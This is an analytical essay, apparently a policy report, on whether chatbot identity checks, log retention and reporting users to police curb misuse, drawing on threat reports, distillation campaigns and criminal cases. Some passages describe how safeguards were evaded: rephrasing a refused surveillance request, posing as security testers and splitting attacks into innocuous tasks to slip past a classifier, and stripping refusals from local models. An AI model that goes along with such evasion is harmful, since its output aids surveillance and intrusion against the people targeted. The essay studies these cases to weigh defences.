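Attackers can also take advantage of a local model's privacy. No company sees the prompts to check for misuse, and a skilled user can remove any refusals the developer trained into the model. Carter and Butchello point out that a developer can't take back a fully released model, so they would make only the lowest-risk biological tools available for anyone to download. If developers applied the same rule to general models, a dissident could still keep one on her laptop to help with leaflets, but nobody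 could anonymously download one that was good at designing viruses.

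## Whether checks and logs stop determined misuse

The more harm the checks and logs prevent, the more exposure is worth accepting. Most public evidence of what they prevent comes from threat reports, in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe some of the users they have banned. The companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can rarely verify the details. Still, one of these cases is the best evidence so far that chat logs can protect dissidents as well as endanger them.

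### A user linked to the Chinese police

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* compares this use of ChatGPT to keeping a diary.

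The status reports described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Operators insulted a dissident named Hui Bo on X, provoked him into arguing back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. Others posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. The user also described the arrest of a young woman in China over a pro-Taiwan tweet, and hostile posters plain-clothes officers put up near the homes of a critic's relatives.

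Officials sometimes exaggerate to impress their superiors, so OpenAI's investigators looked for traces of these operations online. In one prompt, the user said that operators had faked an obituary and gravestone photos for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. Voice of America had reported in October 2023 that a rumour of his death spread on the Chinese internet that August, and the investigators found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary on 24 August. In another prompt, the user mentioned a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. A site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence operation in 2024 had the same words as its logo. The user also claimed that operators had impersonated dissidents on Bluesky before the real people could join. OpenAI found five accounts there in Hui Bo's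 name, all created on 5 December 2024.

The closest match came from a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. In mid-October 2025, shortly before she became prime minister, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit her. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the operation, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. The report listed the operation's hashtags, including a rare Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found that hashtag on several platforms from late October. One X account that used it had also posted insults in January aimed at Li Ying, the exile known online as Teacher Li, so the hashtag linked the operation to the harassment of dissidents.

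OpenAI could not confirm everything. Some claims concerned events offline, and only the social media platforms had the evidence to settle others.

The ban had little measurable effect. One person lost an editing tool, but the operation against Takaichi had already run without ChatGPT, and the user claimed that provincial teams were trying out Chinese models on their own computers. The posts that OpenAI found didn't appear to come from its models. Few people saw them, and according to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Publishing the case probably did more good, because exiles now have a reason to check who is calling when someone claims to be an immigration officer, and platforms have specific accounts and phrases to look for.

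Logs made the discovery possible, because the investigators needed the text of the prompts. A passport check would not have helped them much, because it would probably have driven the user away and OpenAI would never have seen the status reports. A 30-day log might have been enough, since the plan and the status report were two weeks apart and the user described older operations in new prompts, so the case doesn't show that a provider needs years of records. OpenAI's account doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the user.

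The investigators' method would work just as well against a dissident. They took distinctive phrases from private chats and searched for them in public posts. A hostile government with access to the same logs could search them for a sentence from an anonymous leaflet and find the account that drafted it.

OpenAI had found similar users before. Its *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one who wanted help with a proposal for software that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn officials when Uyghurs classed as high-risk were travelling. The company banned the account but could not tell whether anybody had built the software. It called its findings "a limited snapshot" because it sees only what such officials type into ChatGPT.

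### How far the damage had gone

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several more governments and contractors that used Claude to watch people. How much a ban helped in these cases depended largely on how early it came.

| Who used Claude | What for | How far the work had gone |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant, apparently working with Mali's state intelligence service | A system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and write dossiers on phone numbers | The system ran on local computers with a local AI model, so the ban didn't affect it |
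| Two units associated with Iranian security agencies | Surveillance tools, including a browser extension that collected social media users' identities | A member of one unit was already using the extension |
| A developer apparently working for S2T, a surveillance company | Software to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning | Still a pilot; Anthropic found no sign of the later stages being used on real targets |
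| A local Chinese state security bureau | Daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and details of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver | The bureau had turned its method into a manual |

Only the S2T case looks much like prevention. The Malian consultant designed his system to bypass the requirement for a court order, and he needed Claude only to build it. By the time Anthropic banned him, the intelligence service already had the system it wanted.

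Automated safeguards also missed some of this work. In another Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control". Anthropic admits that in a related case Claude complied over many sessions and nothing intervened. The accounts these users monitored included Teacher Li's. Nobody has shown that they worked with the person OpenAI banned, but China's security services were evidently using more than one company's model to watch the same exile.

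### Espionage with Claude Code

Logs and automated detection worked better against a group of hackers in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Claude also slowed them down by reporting passwords that didn't work.

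The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. A classifier that judged each request separately had little evidence of an attack, and the campaign ran for a while before its sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts and notifying organisations as it went. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

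So the measures failed to prevent some of the break-ins but probably reduced the damage. An organisation that knows an intruder is in its network can change its passwords and lock him out. To warn the victims, Anthropic needed to know which networks the hackers had attacked. A system that classified each request and then discarded it might have detected the attacks without leaving any record of the victims. Here too, a month of logs might have been enough, since the investigation took only ten days.

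An identity check could have tested the hackers' claim that they worked for security firms. If Claude had refused to do this kind of work for anyone without proof of their job, as OpenAI's Daybreak now does for some requests, the hackers would have needed a better cover story. A freelance criminal might find that difficult, but an intelligence service can issue a genuine passport in a false name and register a real company.

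### Twenty-four thousand accounts

The case for identity checks is stronger against people who need many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude and copy its abilities. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three had publicly responded.

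The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which a keen user might reach in a couple of months. Anthropic found the scheme by comparing accounts. Some of them sent similar prompts at coordinated times and shared payment methods. IP addresses and other technical data helped to show who was behind them, and in Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Much of the useful evidence was data other than the content of the exchanges, and none of that data came from passport checks.

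A strict check at sign-up would have forced the companies to find thousands of people willing to show their faces and documents, which would have cost far more than getting thousands of email addresses. Anthropic later tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. It also began asking some Claude users for ID in April.

In one of the bigger campaigns that followed, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, another Chinese company. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of the accounts involved, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. The bans barely interrupted a company with money and a reason to continue. This doesn't prove that identity checks fail, because Anthropic asks only some users for ID, and the fraud might have been larger without any checks.

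Copying a model mainly harms Anthropic's business, although the company argues that copies will lack its safeguards and may help hackers or authoritarian governments. Success against mass fraud is weak evidence that the same checks would catch one man stalking his former wife from one account.

### Where misuse goes instead

If a provider bans someone or asks for their passport, they can often carry on elsewhere. Some run an open model on their own computers, where no provider monitors them. Others buy access from a reseller, who opens accounts under false identities or uses stolen credentials and forwards the customer's requests. The provider then sees the reseller's account.

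An identity check can identify the wrong person when access is stolen. Anthropic describes data thieves who took a key for using AI models from one of their victims, a company, and ran further attacks with it for about three weeks. A passport on file for that key would have identified someone at the company.

Some operations split their work among several AI providers. A network of fake dating apps used Claude to write its characters' messages, while other companies' models edited pictures and suggested short replies. The instructions Claude received looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation showed that the operators were charging lonely people to talk to software.

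Providers can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. A tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender led Anthropic to a single user who was mass-producing political tweets in Kenya. Anthropic removed the account and then built detection around the user's behaviour, which may stay the same even if the user changes their name or email address.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's main cybersecurity agency, sees how this movement affects victims. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is a connection that lets other programs use a model.

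Both of those routes avoid the checks that providers apply to their own customers. The NCSC didn't say what share of the attacks used each one, or how many of the attackers had first tried a mainstream provider and been banned. Its statement is therefore good evidence that checks leave large gaps, but it can't show that the checks caused attackers to use these routes. The agency added that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. A hospital that updates its servers and protects its passwords gets some of the benefit that supporters expect from monitoring, without anyone having to read a patient's chats.

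Switching to another model still has drawbacks. A reseller may cheat his customers or disappear, and a model that runs on a laptop is weaker than the best commercial ones. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after the safeguards made the results worse. Its staff moved to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they thought those had weaker protections. The company was determined enough to keep going, but it had to settle for lesser models. Somebody acting on a bad impulse might not bother to look for a second model. The threat reports contain little about such people, because an AI company rarely learns why someone stopped using its model.

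Users with no criminal purpose also go to resellers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so a student there has to use an intermediary. According to Anthropic, these services often save their customers' conversations without telling them. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts, and MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company. If more chatbots begin to require passports, dissidents who can't safely show one may turn to the same services. A business that has made them no promises would then hold their prompts, and the government they fear may be able to obtain them.

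### What banks have learned

Supporters of identity checks borrow the idea from banking, but the record there mostly doesn't support them. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimated that the worldwide system of customer checks and suspicious-transaction reports had affected less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the figures behind the estimate. Criminals generate about $3 trillion a year, and the authorities intercept about $3 billion. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or roughly a hundred dollars for each dollar intercepted.

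More recently, Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter reviewed the research on money-laundering laws and similarly found no evidence that the laws had deterred laundering, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025).

Defenders of the checks have several replies. Pol's percentage compares money intercepted with money earned, so it omits crimes that people abandoned because they saw no way to bank the proceeds, and cases in which bank records helped convict a trafficker whose money had already gone. The $3 trillion total is also a rough estimate, because criminal income goes largely unreported. Nazzari and Reuter blame part of the failure on the United States and other rich countries, which pressed poorer countries to adopt the rules but left out critical elements themselves. If they are right, the record in banking may reflect a system that was badly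 applied.

The first reply is right about Pol's number, but it also needs evidence of deterrence, which Nazzari and Reuter looked for and didn't find. The reply about poor implementation is more persuasive, though it should worry supporters of checks for AI. Governments have had decades to make the banking rules work, with large fines and thousands of inspectors. A chatbot company that checks a few of its users through an outside vendor is unlikely to do better at first.

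An AI provider can often see more of a customer's plans than a bank can, though it learns them from its logs rather than from identity checks. But a hacker with a good enough open model may never need an AI provider, whereas a drug dealer who wants to buy a house will eventually need a bank or something like one.

Banking also shows how success can be mismeasured. Pol (2018), in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness*, complained that official ratings of these regimes label activities as outcomes. For example, Egan and Heim cite the jump in reports after regulators fined the Bank of Boston, but that increase can't show whether anybody laundered less money.

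Counts of banned accounts have the same weakness. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators found them. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that year to 56 per cent in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds in a commentary, *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, that skilled attackers may avoid Claude because Anthropic monitors it, in which case the 832 accounts would not include them.

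### The missing comparison

No AI provider has published a comparison of misuse with and without identity checks. Without one, supporters and critics of the checks can cite people who were caught or who got away, but neither group can say how much a passport requirement affects misuse.

A provider could test whether identity checks reduce misuse by randomly dividing new accounts into three groups. The first would sign up as usual, the second would show a government ID, and the third would present an anonymous credential that limits each person to one account. The provider would apply the same classifiers and retention period to all three. After six months, reviewers who didn't know which group an account belonged to would count confirmed cases of fraud, hacking and harassment. Comparing the third group with the other two would separate the effect of stopping people from returning after a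 ban from the effect of knowing their names.

The trial would need to be large, though not by the standards of a company of OpenAI's size. Suppose reviewers find serious misuse in one ordinary account in 1,000, and an ID check halves that rate. With about 47,000 accounts in each group, the provider would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

A scammer assigned to the passport group can keep opening accounts until he gets one that doesn't require a passport. That would move his misuse into the comparison group and make the checks look more effective than they were. The provider could reduce this problem by introducing the checks in whole countries at different times, in a random order, though the trial would need many more accounts. The provider should also ask other providers whether the same offenders had turned up there, and track what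 resellers charge for verified accounts, since prices should rise if those accounts became hard to fake.

The study should also count the honest users who left. A fall in fraud would look less impressive if a fifth of the users in an authoritarian country had quit when asked for a passport. The provider could publish all of these figures as totals, without releasing anyone's name or chats.

Log retention is easier to study, because a provider already has the records. It could take a few hundred confirmed cases of misuse, show reviewers who hadn't seen them only the last seven, 30 or 90 days of records, and count how many they still recognised. If reviewers caught nearly as many cases with a month of records as with two years, the provider would have little reason to keep older ones. The test would miss offenders who escaped notice under the current system, but it would not further reduce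 users' privacy.

Neither study would settle much about the rarest crimes. If one account in a million belonged to someone planning a killing, the trial would need about 47 million accounts in each group to detect the same halving. Evidence about planned violence has to come mostly from individual cases in which a provider's staff read a worrying conversation and had to decide whether to call the police.

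## When a provider reports a user to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to tell the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later carried out one of the deadliest mass shootings in Canadian history. An automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account. Reviewers read it and found that she had broken the company's rules, and OpenAI banned the account. But they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was the test for a referral, so OpenAI didn't report her. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, gave this account in a letter to Canada's AI minister.

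In February 2026, more than seven months after the ban, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. Sam Altman later apologised for the company's failure to alert the police.

David Eby, the province's premier, said the killings could have been prevented, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. That may be true, but a referral would only have been a first step. Officers might have visited her in the summer of 2025 and found nothing they could act on. The better argument for a referral is that police can check things a chatbot company can't, such as whether there are guns in the house or whether officers have been there before. OpenAI's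 reviewers had to judge how dangerous she was from what they could see of her account.

The second account is a good example for supporters of identity checks. OpenAI found it only after her name became public, so verified names would probably have let it link the two accounts sooner. But if OpenAI had caught the second account and applied the same test, it might only have banned her again, without warning anyone.

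### The looser test

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February. Two days later, O'Leary wrote that the company had loosened its test for referrals "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers who think violence may be imminent can now report a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that under this test OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

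Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the test had changed, but OpenAI didn't answer. The date matters because OpenAI can keep a banned user's chats with no fixed time limit. If it loosened the test in the autumn of 2025, it could have reviewed its recent bans for violence and might have found Van Rootselaar's account months before the shooting.

After a massacre, people can also easily say that they would now recognise the killer. A fairer trial would give reviewers her chats mixed with those of several hundred banned users who never hurt anyone, without telling them which were hers. If the reviewers picked out 300 others along with her, the new test would seem much less effective.

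A plan differs from an outburst mainly in having a target, a means and a time. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she could kill her ex-husband for what he did to their daughter. She has named a target but no weapon or day, so she probably would not have been reported under the old test. Under the new test, her privacy depends more on how a reviewer interprets her tone.

The US Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose chats in an emergency but doesn't require it, as *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article from 虎嗅网 about OpenAI's referrals, points out. Canada's privacy law didn't require it either. Eby concluded that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and called for a national minimum.

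### A stalker in Florida

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI reported a user, and the report may have saved a woman's life. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs in Florida, had dated her for about six months. She ended the relationship by phone in March because she was afraid of how he would react in person. She blocked him, but he kept texting her from temporary numbers. Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* describes one text that arrived while she was inside her gym and contained only the gym's name.

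Zhou told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder a woman. According to the police affidavit, as summarised in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), he planned to wait by her car until she came back from volleyball practice and then shoot her. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the chats to the local sheriff's office about six days before the arrest (凤凰网, *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人*, 2026). Detectives identified the woman, compared the chats with the texts she had received, and arrested Zhou on 29 May.

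Zhou pleaded guilty in August to charges that carried up to 25 years in prison. The judge withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years' probation, with an ankle monitor for the first two. The victim had accepted the plea deal. Zhou's lawyer called the incident a mental health episode and said his client owned no guns.

Nobody can know whether Zhou would have attacked her. The police learned from his chats how far he might go, but the chats weren't their only evidence. He had been harassing her by text for weeks, and she could show them the messages.

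The sheriff's office also had about two months of Zhou's messages. If OpenAI had classified each conversation and then discarded it, it could still have flagged a sentence such as "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month". But the sheriff's office would then have had a few alarming lines instead of a record in which, as one deputy put it, Zhou was rehearsing and planning. Requiring providers to delete logs immediately would make some cases like this one harder to pursue. The case gives little support to passport checks, because OpenAI doesn't ask ordinary ChatGPT users for a passport and the police found Zhou anyway.

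The logs that reached the sheriff contained only Zhou's side of the conversation. His texts to the woman confirmed what he had written, so the missing replies probably made little difference, but in another case they could matter a great deal. Suppose a man is writing a thriller with ChatGPT, which asks him what the killer does next. He types, "I wait outside her gym with the gun." Police who saw only his answer could mistake it for a confession.

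### The report that reached Brazil

*Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) uses the pseudonym João for a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo who talked to ChatGPT for about two months. João asked what certain poisons do to the body and wrote that he liked to see people suffer. He also wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill both him and his eight-year-old son, but the person had refused because of the child.

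OpenAI reported the case to the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Ciberlab, the justice ministry's cybercrime laboratory, passed it to the state police on 16 June 2026. The police arrested the farmer three days later, one day before they believed he would act.

He spent 54 days in custody. On 13 August a court released him because the police still hadn't finished their investigation and prosecutors hadn't charged him. It made him wear an ankle tag and barred him from contact with his son and the boy's mother. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, his lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his queries without ChatGPT's answers.

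This case is harder to judge than Zhou's. The police could hardly have waited for more evidence with a child's life possibly at stake and a date four days away. But they then had almost eight weeks to find some, for instance by looking for the person who had supposedly turned down the money. If the farmer was only describing thoughts that frightened him, he lost 54 days of freedom and his contact with his son because he told a chatbot about them.

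A French case from April probably took a similar route. A 37-year-old man in Strasbourg had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI alerted France through Pharos, a government portal for reporting illegal online content, and a police tactical unit arrested him. Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*, a summary of news coverage, says that officers found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and doctors admitted him to hospital against his will after he left custody.

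It's unclear whether to count this as a mistake. The man had committed no crime that prosecutors could pursue, but he may have needed treatment. A visit from a doctor might have got him the same help without an armed arrest.

### If a hostile government receives the report

The farmer could at least ask an independent court to release him. In a country where judges take orders from the security services, he might have been held for years instead of 54 days.

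Suppose a young man lives where gay sex is a crime. Over several weeks he tells ChatGPT about his boyfriend, and later that his brother has found out and is threatening to tell everyone. He then writes that he will kill his brother on Friday. A reviewer in San Francisco could reasonably see an imminent risk to the brother's life. If OpenAI passes on two months of messages, as it did with Zhou's, the local police may protect the brother and then prosecute the young man and his boyfriend for their relationship.

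OpenAI volunteered the farmer's chats to the FBI, which then passed the information to Brazil. Because Brazil's government hadn't asked for the chats, it didn't have to go through an American court or meet OpenAI's conditions for foreign requests. Once an American agency has a user's messages, the company may have little say over which other governments see them.

Dissidents also sometimes write violent things. A man whose sister has died in police custody may tell Claude that the interior minister deserves a bullet. An American reviewer would probably read this as grief, but the minister's police would welcome it as evidence against him.

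Writing an ordinary leaflet or asking how to reach a journalist shouldn't meet OpenAI's test for referring a user to the police. No known referral has put a dissident in the hands of a hostile government. But OpenAI hasn't published which countries receive its reports, so outsiders would struggle to tell if one had.

OpenAI could reduce the exposure by sending only the threat and the user's identity at first, and withholding the other messages until a court ordered their release. That would help the young man with the boyfriend but hurt the thriller writer, whose best defence is the rest of the conversation. A provider that wants to protect both would have to read the whole record and consider what the receiving government might do with each part of it. A reviewer who has never lived in the country may not be able to do this well.

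### A user who treated Claude as a diary

Anthropic also reports users. In one case, its software flagged the chats of a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. After an employee read the chats and judged the threat credible, the company told the local police. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, reports that she now faces a felony charge of making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a diary.

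If she meant to do it, Anthropic may have prevented several deaths. But people write things in diaries because they don't expect anybody to read them. A threat normally has to reach someone to frighten them, and hers reached the sheriff only through Anthropic. The French prosecutors dropped their case partly for this sort of reason, while Florida filed a serious charge, so similar messages can have very different consequences depending on where the user lives.

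Therapists have faced a version of this problem for decades. In Tarasoff (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Critics worried that patients would stop talking about violent thoughts. The Chinese article about Zhou describes the same conflict in OpenAI's policy, since a user who fears being reported may hide the thoughts he most needs help with. Many chatbot users have never read the company's policy, whereas a therapist can at least explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session and ask a patient what he meant.

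### Two hundred reports in three months

In August 2026 OpenAI declined to tell *The Washington Post* how many users it had reported to the police. On 30 October it disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots.

Rijo notes that the company didn't say which countries or agencies received the 200 referrals, how many users or conversations they came from, how many concerned a specific victim, or how many led to an arrest or a charge. It also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the looser test has produced more referrals.

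To support its claim, OpenAI linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, where Zhou lived. The other was about the Brazilian farmer, whom prosecutors hadn't charged by the time the court released him. Waldvogel and De Vynck found only a handful of publicly known criminal cases in which an AI company had volunteered a user's chats. Outsiders can therefore examine only a tiny share of these reports. That share is probably unrepresentative, because a guilty plea is much more likely to make the news than a police visit that ends with an apology.

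OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It hasn't committed to including how many referrals it makes in each country or how many turn out to be wrong.

### Why good filters still produce false alarms

Violence is so rare that even a very accurate system will wrongly accuse many people. Suppose a provider has a billion users and 1,000 of them are planning violence (all figures here are invented for illustration). An automated filter catches 90 per cent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of everyone else. Human reviewers then read every flagged account, keeping 80 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones.

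| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Accounts the filter flags | 900 | About 100,000 |
| Users the reviewers report to the police | 720 | About 1,000 |

The filter wrongly flags only one innocent user in 10,000, but there are so many innocent users that fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. Reviewers discard 99 per cent of the false flags. Even so, about 58 per cent of the people they report to the police aren't planning anything, and the system misses 280 people who are. Reviewers also read the chats of another 99,000 innocent users whom they don't report.

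The result depends heavily on how many users are planning violence. If 10,000 were, the same system would report 7,200 of them and still about 1,000 innocent people, so nearly nine reports in ten would be right. If only 100 were, the system would report 72 of them, and more than nine reports in ten would be wrong. A provider can't easily learn the number, because most people who think about violence never carry it out, and some who do carry it out never mention it to a chatbot.

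Suppose that, in the same example, the provider responds to a shooting by telling its reviewers to report more borderline cases. They then report 95 per cent of the true flags, but also 3 per cent of the false ones. The police receive reports on 855 dangerous people instead of 720, and on about 3,000 innocent people instead of 1,000. That is roughly 15 more innocent people reported for each additional person who was planning violence.

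Many people would accept that trade if a false report led to a polite conversation with an officer, but the trade looks worse if the report leads to a tactical unit at the door or 54 days in a cell. The harm from a mistake depends largely on the police force that receives the report, which the provider can't control.

### Who would be among the false flags

In its April statement on community safety, OpenAI acknowledged that people discuss violence in ways that are "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous". Only the last should lead to a report, but the other four can look much like it. A crime novelist might ask how long a poison takes to work, or a journalist might paste in a militia's threats for translation. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who is terrified by unwanted thoughts of hurting his baby might describe them in detail, seeking reassurance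 that he won't act on them.

An abuse survivor can trigger a filter just by repeating her husband's threats, and if she is angry, she may add some of her own. A careful reviewer who reads the whole conversation should see who is threatening whom, but if the provider reports it to the police, officers could come to a home she shares with him.

The average error rate hides this concentration. In the example, suppose that one user in 1,000, or a million people, often writes about violence for an innocent reason. If the filter wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, they account for 50,000 of the 100,000 false flags, and everybody else has a chance of about one in 20,000 of being wrongly flagged. The provider could truthfully say that its filter almost never makes a mistake, even though a reporter who covers a civil war might have a one in 20 chance of being wrongly flagged.

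Reviewers who don't know a dissident's country may also misread what the dissident writes. A slogan that sounds murderous in translation may be an old football chant, and a reference to "the last king" may be a joke or a death threat. Reviewers need local knowledge or time to learn the context, and in an emergency they may have neither.

### Canada's bill

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after Tumbler Ridge. Despite its name, the bill also covers AI chatbots with more users than a threshold the government hasn't set yet. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk that their products encourage suicide or violence, publish a safety plan, and take emergency measures in a crisis. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law. The maximum fine would be 5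 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater.

The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) describes the emergency measures as protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. Such a protocol could range from showing a helpline number to calling the police. Much of the bill's detail will come from later regulations, and Wyatt Tessari L’Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety group, told the news agency that the law's effectiveness depended on that detail. Eby may therefore get his national threshold for reports to the police or something much vaguer.

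As of 5 December 2026, the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments succeed. The bill must then also pass the Senate. The most prominent disputes at the committee have been over a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech.

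Even after the bill passes, the rules will take time. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes a Conservative MP who told the House that the government expected to need 12 to 18 months or more to set up the regulator and issue rules or guidance. OpenAI may therefore keep deciding for itself which Canadians to report until 2028.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had argued against a lower reporting threshold soon after the shooting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he accepted that with hindsight a report would have been better than a ban. But he thought that a legal duty to report suspicious users would push companies to watch everyone more closely, and that a low threshold would send the police after people who had done nothing. He also saw no obvious limit to such a duty, because the logic for reporting what someone types to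 a chatbot would also apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online.

Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* compares chatbot conversations to private messages because normally only the user and the provider can see them. Canada's previous online safety bill, which died in 2025, exempted private messaging and, with a narrow exception for child sexual abuse, freed companies from any duty to search for harmful content. The government added these protections after an earlier proposal drew heavy criticism for encouraging companies to monitor users and report them quickly to the police. C-34 raises similar questions, and Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the rights it may affect.

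The comparison with private messages is only partly convincing. A phone company carries messages between people, but a chatbot company's own product answers the user and may help him plan. OpenAI had also read Van Rootselaar's chats before it decided not to report them. Requiring companies to report chats that their reviewers have already judged dangerous would add less surveillance than requiring them to search for such chats.

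Geist's argument about incentives is stronger. Families of shooting victims in Canada and Florida have sued OpenAI, and Florida has also sued the company and opened a criminal investigation. OpenAI can expect lawsuits and a summons to Ottawa if it fails to report a killer, but only a few days of news coverage if it reports a harmless man in Strasbourg. Large fines would make this imbalance worse unless the law also penalised careless reports.

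Geist wants companies to publish the standards they use to decide whom to report, along with yearly totals, rather than lower the threshold for reporting. If the published standards seem too strict, he would have the government set uniform ones. Eby could agree with much of this, since he also wants every company to follow the same rule. They disagree mainly about whether that rule should lead to more reports.

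Totals alone wouldn't show whether the reports were justified. A provider that reports 200 people in three months may have found would-be killers or frightened harmless novelists. It could ask each police force what happened next, and publish how many of the people it reported had a weapon, had already threatened the victim directly, or turned out to be harmless. To find cases it missed, it could check after each major attack whether the attacker had an account and, if so, what its reviewers had decided about it. The police won't always answer, and a hostile government might lie, but even partial answers would start to show whether reviewers can tell someone like Zhou from a thriller writer.

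## How often governments and others obtain chat records

Governments, courts and thieves can obtain chats that a provider never chose to share. People who want providers to keep broad records tend to think this happens too rarely to outweigh the benefits, while people who want anonymous use expect any large store of chats to be exposed eventually. So far, governments have requested the records of very few chatbot users. But their requests are increasing quickly, and a copyright suit, data breaches and a bankruptcy have put far more records at risk.

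### Requests from governments

OpenAI publishes the number of government requests it receives every six months. The numbers in brackets in the table show how many requests it disclosed some data after. The table omits the first half of 2025, and OpenAI's headline figures for 2026 count only requests, not disclosures.

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 (0) | 37 (24) |
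| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) | 71 (54) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) | 309 (209) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

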